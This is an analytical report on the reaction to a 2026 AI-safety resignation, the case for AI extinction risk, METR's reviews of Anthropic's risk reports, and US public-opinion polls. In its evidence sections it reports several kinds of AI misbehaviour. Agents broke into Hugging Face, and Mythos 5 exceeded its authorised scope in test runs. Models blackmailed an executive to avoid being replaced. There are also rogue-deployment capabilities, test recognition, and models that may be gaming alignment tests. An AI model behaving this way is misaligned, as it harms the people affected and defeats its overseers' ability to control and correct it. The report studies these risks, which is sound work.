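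Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, had never before seen an AI warning reach a group chat she shares with reporters on other subjects. One of them, an arts and culture writer, asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Examples like these show that the warning reached people who do not normally follow AI, and there are few comparable examples from the 2024 and February 2026 resignations. Journalists who called the warning mainstream that week relied mainly on such examples and on X's counter. Counts of front pages, broadcast audiences and online searches would show more reliably how much of the public noticed.

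### Why this warning spread

By Lichtenberg's count, this was at least the fifth notable resignation or joint statement about safety from the leading AI companies since 2023. Some of the earlier ones came from people far better known than Coxon. Any explanation of why this one reached so many people also has to explain why the earlier ones spread less.

The summer's incidents with AI agents must have made the warning easier to believe. Forlini and her editor, Jeremy Kahn, thought the break-in at Hugging Face had given people a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Coxon told Axios that the danger was evident from the recent incidents, and Marks cited them too. But OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked a week later for ways to slow down, the public reaction was much smaller. Their statement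 was cautious and did not mention extinction, so the incidents may not have had much effect until someone gave a blunter warning.

People's own experience of AI may also have helped. Benthall (2026) noted in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the subject had returned to the news just as the companies' products were taking off. Someone who has watched an agent work through a long task alone may find it easier to imagine one doing something its developer never asked for. This is plausible, but little besides the timing supports it. Nobody compared people who use agents with people who don't, and the anecdotes from that week are mostly about non-technical friends and relatives, who may or may not have used agents.

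The coming stock-market listings gave investors a reason to follow the story. Anthropic was weeks from going public at a valuation that, Axios reported, could reach $2 trillion. Many readers saw Hubinger's reply as either a disastrous public-relations mistake or a calculated use of fear to promote the company, and the dispute over which it was kept people talking. However, the listings do not explain why TMZ or Sheryl Crow took an interest.

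Several writers thought confirmation from current staff mattered most. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport pointed out that former employees had made such claims before, and found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Paddo argued that this support turned one person's claim into something closer to a disclosure, and borrowed the term "preference cascade" from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had used it to describe the episode. It means that people who have kept an opinion private voice it because they see others doing so, which encourages still more people to speak.

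The view counts partly support this. By 10 September, Hubinger's reply had far more views than the Coxon post it answered, and more than six times as many as Leike's resignation. But Coxon's opening post had nearly four times as many views as Hubinger's reply, so many people probably saw the accusation on X without seeing the confirmation there. Hubinger also replied so soon that nobody can tell how the thread would have done without him. Insiders had agreed about the danger before, most prominently in May 2023, when the heads of the three leading companies signed a statement on extinction. In 2026, though, a serving head of alignment science gave a number and admitted that there was no plan, in reply to someone who had just accused his employer of gambling with people's lives.

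Coxon's warning differed from those of the safety researchers who had resigned over the previous two years, though Paddo considers them similar and so doubts that the message itself made the difference. Coxon told readers that AI could kill them, gave a date, and said that the people building it agreed. A reader needed no background in AI to understand him or pass the message on. Leike's best-known complaint was that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes" had taken second place to products, which a reader could take as criticism of how one company was run. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was one, and referred readers to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", as Gizmodo reported.

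He also had help with the launch. The *Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared his posts within 15 minutes. Skeptics treated this as evidence of a coordinated campaign. Paddo thinks it was an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it, and this seems the simpler explanation. Advance publicity can explain a fast start, but hardly interest on this scale. However, X tends to show a post to more people when others are already responding to it. A small early advantage can therefore grow very large, so Coxon's roughly 28-fold lead over Leike in views does not mean the public was 28 times more interested.

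Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres when this happened. Lichtenberg and Axios both consider that backlash important. It had barely begun when Leike resigned, and it fits the timing better than the listings do. It also helps explain why senators of both parties responded within about two days.

### The complaint that he offered no remedy or proof

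Forlini thought Coxon was more likely to cause anxiety than change. She wrote that he had not named a project that regulators could shut down or an executive who should resign, and had not proposed legislation. He also had not published emails or screenshots to show that leaders had ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of specific negligence.

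The complaint goes too far on remedies. Coxon had called for a coordinated slowdown and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he did not explain how either would work, including who would enforce a ban and what would have to happen before it ended.

The complaint about proof is stronger. In his interview with Axios, Coxon made general observations, such as that models now recognise when someone is testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He did not describe any manager overruling a safety concern, and he had said that he saw no such compromise at Anthropic. His charge that the companies were acting irresponsibly therefore depends on the view that racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible in itself, however carefully a company behaves. The reports on the July break-in did document something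 going wrong, but Coxon added nothing to them.

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill raised a different objection in a response that Willison (2026) quotes. People were naturally asking how AI would kill everyone, he wrote, and the answers always relied on "hand-wavy extrapolation into the future". He gave Coxon's mention of attacks on critical infrastructure as an example. Cantrill recalled causing unjustified panic among less technical people when he was young, and warned other engineers against repeating his mistake.

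## How strong was the case that AI could cause human extinction?

Cantrill's complaint about hand-waving is easier to judge once somebody writes the extrapolation out. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gave a short version three days after Coxon resigned. Joe Benton had left that team in late August and was about to join METR. Like other versions of the argument, his needs four premises:

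1. AI comes to exceed people at most tasks.
2. Nobody can reliably give such a system the aims its developers intend.
3. A system with other aims would seek resources and resist correction.
4. People could not stop it before it killed everyone, on purpose or as a side effect.

The case was strong enough to take seriously, but it did not support any particular probability of extinction. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI's abilities were growing fast and that alignment was unreliable. There was weaker evidence that misaligned systems would resist correction, and hardly any on whether people could stop one that did.

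### Evidence for and against each premise

In March 2025, METR researchers reported that the length of software task an AI agent could finish half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had defeated mathematicians for decades. The ability that matters most to the argument is doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying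 it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The best objection is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. A model can try a proof repeatedly because a computer can check each attempt immediately, but nobody can check a diplomatic strategy that way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in most real-world tasks, human limitations are not severe enough for AI to far outperform people. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken their general claim but do not settle those two predictions, which matter because both abilities would help an AI system that was trying to take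 power from people.

People could think well of existing models and still worry about alignment. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future systems. He would probably have trusted the considered values of one current model, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human. The agent incidents of 2026 gave others reason to share his concern. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gave new figures on one of them. Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised and affected real people or organisations in nine of the test's 43 runs. It was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

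An optimist can point to the other 34 runs. Engineers rarely get a product right the first time. They fix faults as they find them, which works as long as they can see the faults and recover from them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. If it has, developers could learn little from better scores about how a model will act when the stakes are real.

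The premise about resisting correction rests on the observation that almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, computers and access, and impossible for a system to reach after someone switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A system whose only aim was to prove theorems would still have a reason to acquire more computers, and to stop its operators from giving them to someone else.

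Some experiments fit this prediction. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several developers managed email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Further evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without their developers' knowledge or permission.

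But Anthropic's researchers had designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model few other options. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and some gave up their own runs to help others, which a system bent on its own survival would not do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) read the same events as support for their fears, because the agents sought resources and internet access and chose leaders. The sacrifices are compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will protect itself only when that serves its aim. An agent that copied itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown, without a prompt or test exercise pushing it to do so, would be much stronger evidence.

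Technology journalist Carl Franzen raised a different objection in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This is the weaker of his two arguments. Intelligence helps an agent reach its aims, but highly intelligent people have had terrible aims, and he does not explain why AI would be different.

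His other argument, that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side, is among the best objections to the claim that nobody could stop a misaligned system. Narayanan and Kapoor add that intelligence is not the same as power, because a system can use only the access it has. People can limit that access, audit the system's work and build in automatic cut-offs. However, the defending AIs would have had similar training and might share the attackers' faults or adopt their viewpoint, as METR's AI analyst did with the Hugging Face agents.

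Killing everyone would also be much harder than breaking into companies. A hostile system would have to reach billions of people, including those in remote places, while governments fought back. To keep running afterwards, it would need to operate its own power stations and factories. Defenders of the argument answer that a superintelligence could find methods that people have not thought of. That may be true, but it is the kind of claim Cantrill objected to, and no experiment so far has provided evidence either way. A permanent loss of human control would be easier to cause than extinction and would still count as an existential catastrophe.

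### What a stated probability means

When Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, he was stating a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count. He considered the outcome more likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten balls. He gave only a lower limit, so his private estimate could have been 11% or 60%. His figure also covers only ten years. A steady risk that adds up to 10% over that period is about 1% a year, and if it continued for a century, the total would be about 65%.

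Nobody can check the accuracy of extinction forecasts the way they can with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days, we can see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk, since forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a tested theory to derive them from. This is a good reason to ignore the difference between 5% and 10%, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, because a government that does nothing also relies on a guess that the chance is small.

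Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises makes it easier to see where two people disagree. In the invented example below, Ruth and Omar each estimate how likely each premise is if the ones above it are true.

| Premise | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to exceed people at most tasks | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody can reliably give it the intended aims | 40% | 70% |
| A misaligned system seeks resources and resists correction | 25% | 60% |
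| People cannot stop it before it kills everyone | 20% | 60% |
| All four | 1% | about 20% |

Ruth's result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01, and Omar's is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.2016. Their estimates for each premise differ by at most a factor of three, but Omar's result is about 20 times Ruth's. If Ruth adopted only Omar's estimate of how likely people are to fail to stop such a system, her result would rise only to 3%.

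Ruth's estimate would be too low if, for the last premise, she imagined people stopping the AI of 2026 rather than a system that had already surpassed them and was resisting. The total also leaves out other ways AI could lead to deaths, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI to design a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book gave the anniversary post its title, treat the last three premises as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, so nearly all their uncertainty is about whether anyone will build it.

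### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys show that researchers beyond a few companies shared Hubinger's fear. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the largest ones. In her 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In late 2023, she surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

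There are reasons to doubt these answers. Grace's team asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers surveyed were apparently reacting to the wording, and few had probably worked out an estimate beforehand. Only about 15% of the people invited took part.

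Forecasters with a record of accuracy have been less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged. Superforecasters earned that name by predicting events within a year or so, such as elections, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to predictions about the end of the century.

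Severin Field's smaller survey, published in early 2025, suggests one reason for the disagreement. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the argument may persuade people, or people who are already worried may read about it. All of these surveys came before the agent incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers thought that September.

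### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

While surveys cover the distant future, Anthropic has tried to assess the danger from models it has already built, and METR has checked its work. The company published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to one blog analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

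Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm. It considered severe misalignment running undetected through a whole model "very unlikely", based on four arguments drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It claimed that each argument alone showed only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could make a strong case, but only if they did not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic itself listed one possible shared reason, that models may recognise tests more often than its staff believe. Another limitation was that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

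On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

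The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do the research.

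Both sides of the extinction debate can therefore cite METR. Sceptics can point out that independent evaluators with unusual access judged the current danger low. People worried about the future can reply that the danger was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that companies are spending enormous sums to remove that limit. METR assessed the models of July 2026, so its finding is limited evidence of how dangerous their successors will be. It does give reason to think that evaluators might not notice in time if the danger grows.

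Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argued in an essay written in a personal capacity that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She considers the companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and says outside investigators should first produce and publish far more evidence. She also argues that nobody can confidently limit the risk even over a period of months, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce much more powerful systems. Her argument weakens confident predictions of extinction as much as confident reassurances.

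### Broader objections

Several sceptics thought the argument was flawed in its framing, before any of its premises were considered. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, wrote that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the numbers. He argued that the industry had set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and that journalists then assumed the people making AI must know best. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who had lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

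Ball is right about the limits of the insiders' expertise. Someone who trains language models knows a good deal about how hard it is to align them, but may know no more than other educated people about epidemics, armies or how governments behave in an emergency, all of which bear on whether people could stop a hostile system. This is a reason to consult more kinds of expert, but it does not show that the insiders are wrong. On 14 September, the technology writer Karl Bode went further in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), dismissing the extinction claim as wholly unsubstantiated and saying that no evidence showed software was about to gain full human awareness. The extinction argument does not depend on awareness, because just as a chess program can win without wanting to, a system could pursue a harmful aim without being aware of anything.

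In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), the political writer Michael Lind argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as a single technology. He sees it as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and thinks existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with the threats from each. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had made a similar point that month, writing that there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

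Lind's approach suits most harms from AI. A faulty medical model, for example, is a problem for medical regulators. The approach fits agents less well, because companies sell the same general model to hospitals, banks and armies, and a fault in its training reaches all of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not serving any of these sectors at the time. Courts also act mostly after harm has occurred, which would be too late in the case of extinction. The approach would look stronger if prosecutors or regulators used existing law against a company for an agent's actions and other companies then became more careful.

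Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most complete alternative. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it could change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies must build products with it and organisations must change how they work, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that there will be time to find failures while AI is doing less critical work, and that no sensible institution will give a system control of anything vital before it has proved reliable. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to stop the technology from spreading.

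The two sides disagree mostly about how fast AI will advance and how cautiously people will deploy it. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside AI companies, so it could proceed before hospitals or banks adopted the technology. In the summer's incidents, agents also took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that hijacking a few servers is very far from gaining political or military power. Their case would be stronger if AI-led research still faced long delays for experiments, computing power and human review, or if critical institutions held back until agents had a good safety record. Rapid gains from automated research would support the people who fear extinction, as would companies giving agents control of important systems because competitors had done so.

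Another objection is that past predictions of catastrophe have failed. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists examples including the population bomb and peak oil. Such failures are a good reason to demand evidence from anyone predicting disaster. But they cannot show that human extinction is impossible, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, no one would be alive to record it. CSIS accepts that one technology, nuclear weapons, does pose an existential risk.

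### The charge that it was marketing

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in persuading investors that its technology was powerful. Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, had already argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that apocalyptic warnings helped AI companies sell their products, because businesses may feel unable to ignore something so powerful.

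In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, updated the argument for the year of the listings. He accepts that the risks may be real and the speakers sincere, but argues that a warning can still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. Customers may conclude that AI capable of wiping out civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as answering emails.

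The cruder version of the charge, that the warnings are a deliberate trick, doesn't fit the facts well. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. Hinton had left Google and had no stock market listing to promote. A company that tells investors its product might kill everyone also invites governments to restrict or ban it. Competition, which Coxon and Marks both blamed, is a more ordinary explanation for why companies build technology they fear.

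Amodei made a related defence of Anthropic in October, after the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin had accused the company of not living up to its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin had pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion in computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei listed steps that he said had cost the company money, including supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, delaying the release of its Mythos model, applying strict filters against biological weapons, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

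Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's steps had been costly, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. The list is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean some of what they say about danger, even if they also profit from saying it. It does not show that they put safety above growth, and Calvin's list suggests that they often do not.

Internal messages would be stronger evidence of whether the warnings were sincere. Messages showing that executives had planned the warnings to raise the share price, or had privately laughed at them, would confirm the charge of insincerity. Messages showing that executives were as frightened in private as in public would count strongly against it, as would a company accepting binding rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals. Serazio's version does not depend on anyone's motives, so it needs different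 evidence. Researchers could test it by showing investors or business customers the same product with and without an extinction warning and asking what they would pay.

Anthropic's stock market listing does little to show whether the company exaggerated the risk to attract investors. The company went public on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that its shares rose 17% on the first day. The warnings did not scare off investors, but the price can't show whether they attracted any, because Anthropic's sales were also growing rapidly. Some critics suspected a different commercial motive, that a coordinated slowdown would protect the leading companies, but that is an objection to the companies' proposals. A motive for exaggerating a risk is a reason to check the evidence for it, but does not show whether the risk is real.

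### The charge that it distracts from present harms

Critics made this charge during the warnings of 2023. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that the foremost concern should be the known ways AI can cause suffering, such as facial recognition that limits basic freedoms and faked images and videos. It added that researchers who dealt with these problems would also reduce existential risk, without having to make extinction a global priority.

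In September 2026 Bode made this charge against the press. He wrote that US regulators no longer functioned, and that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously missing from the coverage. Companies were meanwhile using automation to make health care harder to get and to weaken organised labour. Bode did think people could well use AI agents to develop biological weapons or take down a power grid. Franzen likewise worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting by itself.

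The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had already tested this charge in three experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the US and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that a person can worry about both at once.

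It does not answer Bode's argument, because newspapers and legislatures can attend to fewer issues at once than people can. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend the same month on hiring software. If the critics are right, the numbers of news stories, hearings and bills about present harms should fall below their earlier trends after 8 September. If attention to present harms and extinction rose together, the extinction warning may have brought new allies to people working on discrimination or child safety. The measures politicians choose also matter, because requirements to test models and report incidents can help with both kinds of harm, while a rule that covers only superintelligence would not help someone whom a faulty program has rejected for a job.

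As a compromise, a 2025 Brookings analysis advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, and approved of governments' decision to set existential risks aside for the time being. It added that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached general human intelligence. That advice depends on people recognizing when those measures are needed, and METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal this.

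## How worried was the American public, and how was the worry measured?

In two national polls in September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Fewer thought extinction likely, and more people feared what others would do with AI than what AI agents would do by themselves. Well before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, most Americans wanted AI companies to go slowly. It is unclear how much his warning added to public worry, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question shortly before and after it.

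### The main polls

Public First, a London polling company, began interviewing Americans for the news site *Politico* on 13 September, five days after the resignation. It asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), although Public First asked about risk rather than fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

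YouGov has polled Americans about AI ending humanity since 2023, and it published new results on 15 September in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. It also asked about the seriousness of AI's risks in its weekly poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, which it described in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

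Two university-based pollsters published results later. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) on 30 September. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published its results on 8 October. Labow (2026) summarised them in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

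| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample and method | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Published 15 September | US adults, online, from a panel that anyone can join | How concerned are you that AI could cause the end of humanity? | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Public First for *Politico* | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
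| CBS News | Published 18 September | US adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most worried |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | 18–21 September | US adults, online, from a panel that anyone can join | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
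| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel, online and by phone | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |

### How far to trust the samples

NORC picks households at random and invites them to join AP-NORC's panel, which doesn't accept volunteers. Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers for its AI poll in March. YouGov lets anyone sign up, then selects members who together resemble the country, according to the methods note in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also weights the answers, counting some people's replies more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, race, education, past votes and a few other respects.

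Weighting can't remove every difference between people who volunteer for surveys and people who don't. Volunteers may spend more time online, for example, where Coxon's posts spread. Max Roser, who founded the statistics site Our World in Data, left opt-in polls out of a comparison he published in November. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its random panel the same question, 3% agreed.

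Such errors matter most for answers that few people sincerely hold, because a small number of respondents who click without reading can multiply the number who appear to hold them. So if Public First used a volunteer panel, its figure of 17% who thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain" is less reliable than its 63% total.

Even a perfectly random sample will contain too many worried people, or too few, by luck. The margin of error measures how large that error is likely to be. For the 2,064 people in the *Politico* poll, the calculation is:

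1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,064) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The two 0.5s represent an evenly split answer, which gives the largest margin of error. Multiplying by 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to cover 95% of random samples. If Public First had chosen its respondents at random, the share of all Americans who saw at least a moderate risk would probably lie between 61% and 65%.

Public First interviewed 2,064 adults and published a margin of error of 2.2 points. CBS News (2026) interviewed the same number for an AI poll in May but gave a margin of 2.7 points, probably because of weighting. When a pollster counts some replies more heavily than others, the result depends on fewer people than the sample size suggests. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that weighting the center's summer survey of 1,320 adults had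 the same effect as dividing the sample by 1.67, which raised the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. Public First's true margin was probably also wider than 2.2 points, but not nearly wide enough to turn its majority into a minority.

No margin of error covers mistakes that come from the choice of question, and with AI these were often larger.

### What Quinnipiac's respondents feared

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The headline figure of 73% combines the 38% who said they were very concerned and the 35% who said they were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. People who have barely thought about the subject can easily answer "somewhat concerned" when an interviewer has just mentioned human survival, so the 38% is a better guide to how many took the danger seriously.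 That is still more than the 25% who had little or no concern.

The pollsters then asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater worry for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

These results are compatible with the 73%, because people can also threaten human survival with AI. Someone who fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a pathogen could answer "very concerned" to the first question and "humans" to the second. The 73% therefore does not measure how many Americans shared Coxon's fear of self-improving AI. The 33% does not measure this either, since many people who put human misuse first may have feared the agents almost as much. The answers show that, three weeks after a warning about AI acting by itself, the older fear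 of people misusing AI was still more common.

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. In March the figures were 55% and, according to Roser, 34%. The simple formula gives the March poll of 1,397 people a margin of error of 2.6 points, so a two-point change could easily be due to chance. Before that, the share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

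The flat result counts against the idea that September's news turned the public against AI in general. But Coxon had warned about future systems and this question was about everyday life, so his warning may still have had an effect.

### How the wording changed the answer

The more a question asked people to commit to a probability, the fewer agreed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned. In *Politico*'s, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported an early June poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Some of the gap between 27% and the September figures may be a real increase, but the questions differ too much to tell.

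People can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely. Quinnipiac's wording also made it easier to agree, because "could potentially threaten" covers even a remote chance. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair only if a risk of any size counts.

"Moderate" is vague too. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might call it "moderate" because extinction would be so bad, while someone else with the same estimate might consider only the probability and call it "very small". "Almost certain" is clearer, and the 17% who chose it were far more pessimistic than AI researchers, whose median estimates in the 2023 survey were between 5% and 10%. Some of the 17% presumably meant it, but others may have chosen the most extreme answer to show how strongly they felt.

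Survey respondents also readily call other disasters likely. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked about several possible causes of human extinction in turn. 70% of respondents said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said the same of an act of God, 44% of AI and 25% of an alien invasion. Since a quarter of people said this about aliens, some of the agreement about AI probably reflects a habit of answering "likely" rather than a settled belief. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, and AI ranked well below nuclear weapons.

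Giving people the option not to answer also lowers the figures. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology, which it didn't name, would cause the end of the human race. It found 41% concerned and 45% not, so about one in seven took neither side, compared with about one in fifty in Quinnipiac's poll. "Will cause the end" is also much stronger than "could potentially threaten". These differences could account for most of the gap between 41% and 73%.

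AP-NORC's 64% is close to *Politico*'s 63%, but AP-NORC hadn't mentioned extinction. People can think AI is developing too fast because of electricity bills, schools or work. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator* as a film that people relate to. A question about pace counts worries about jobs and extinction together.

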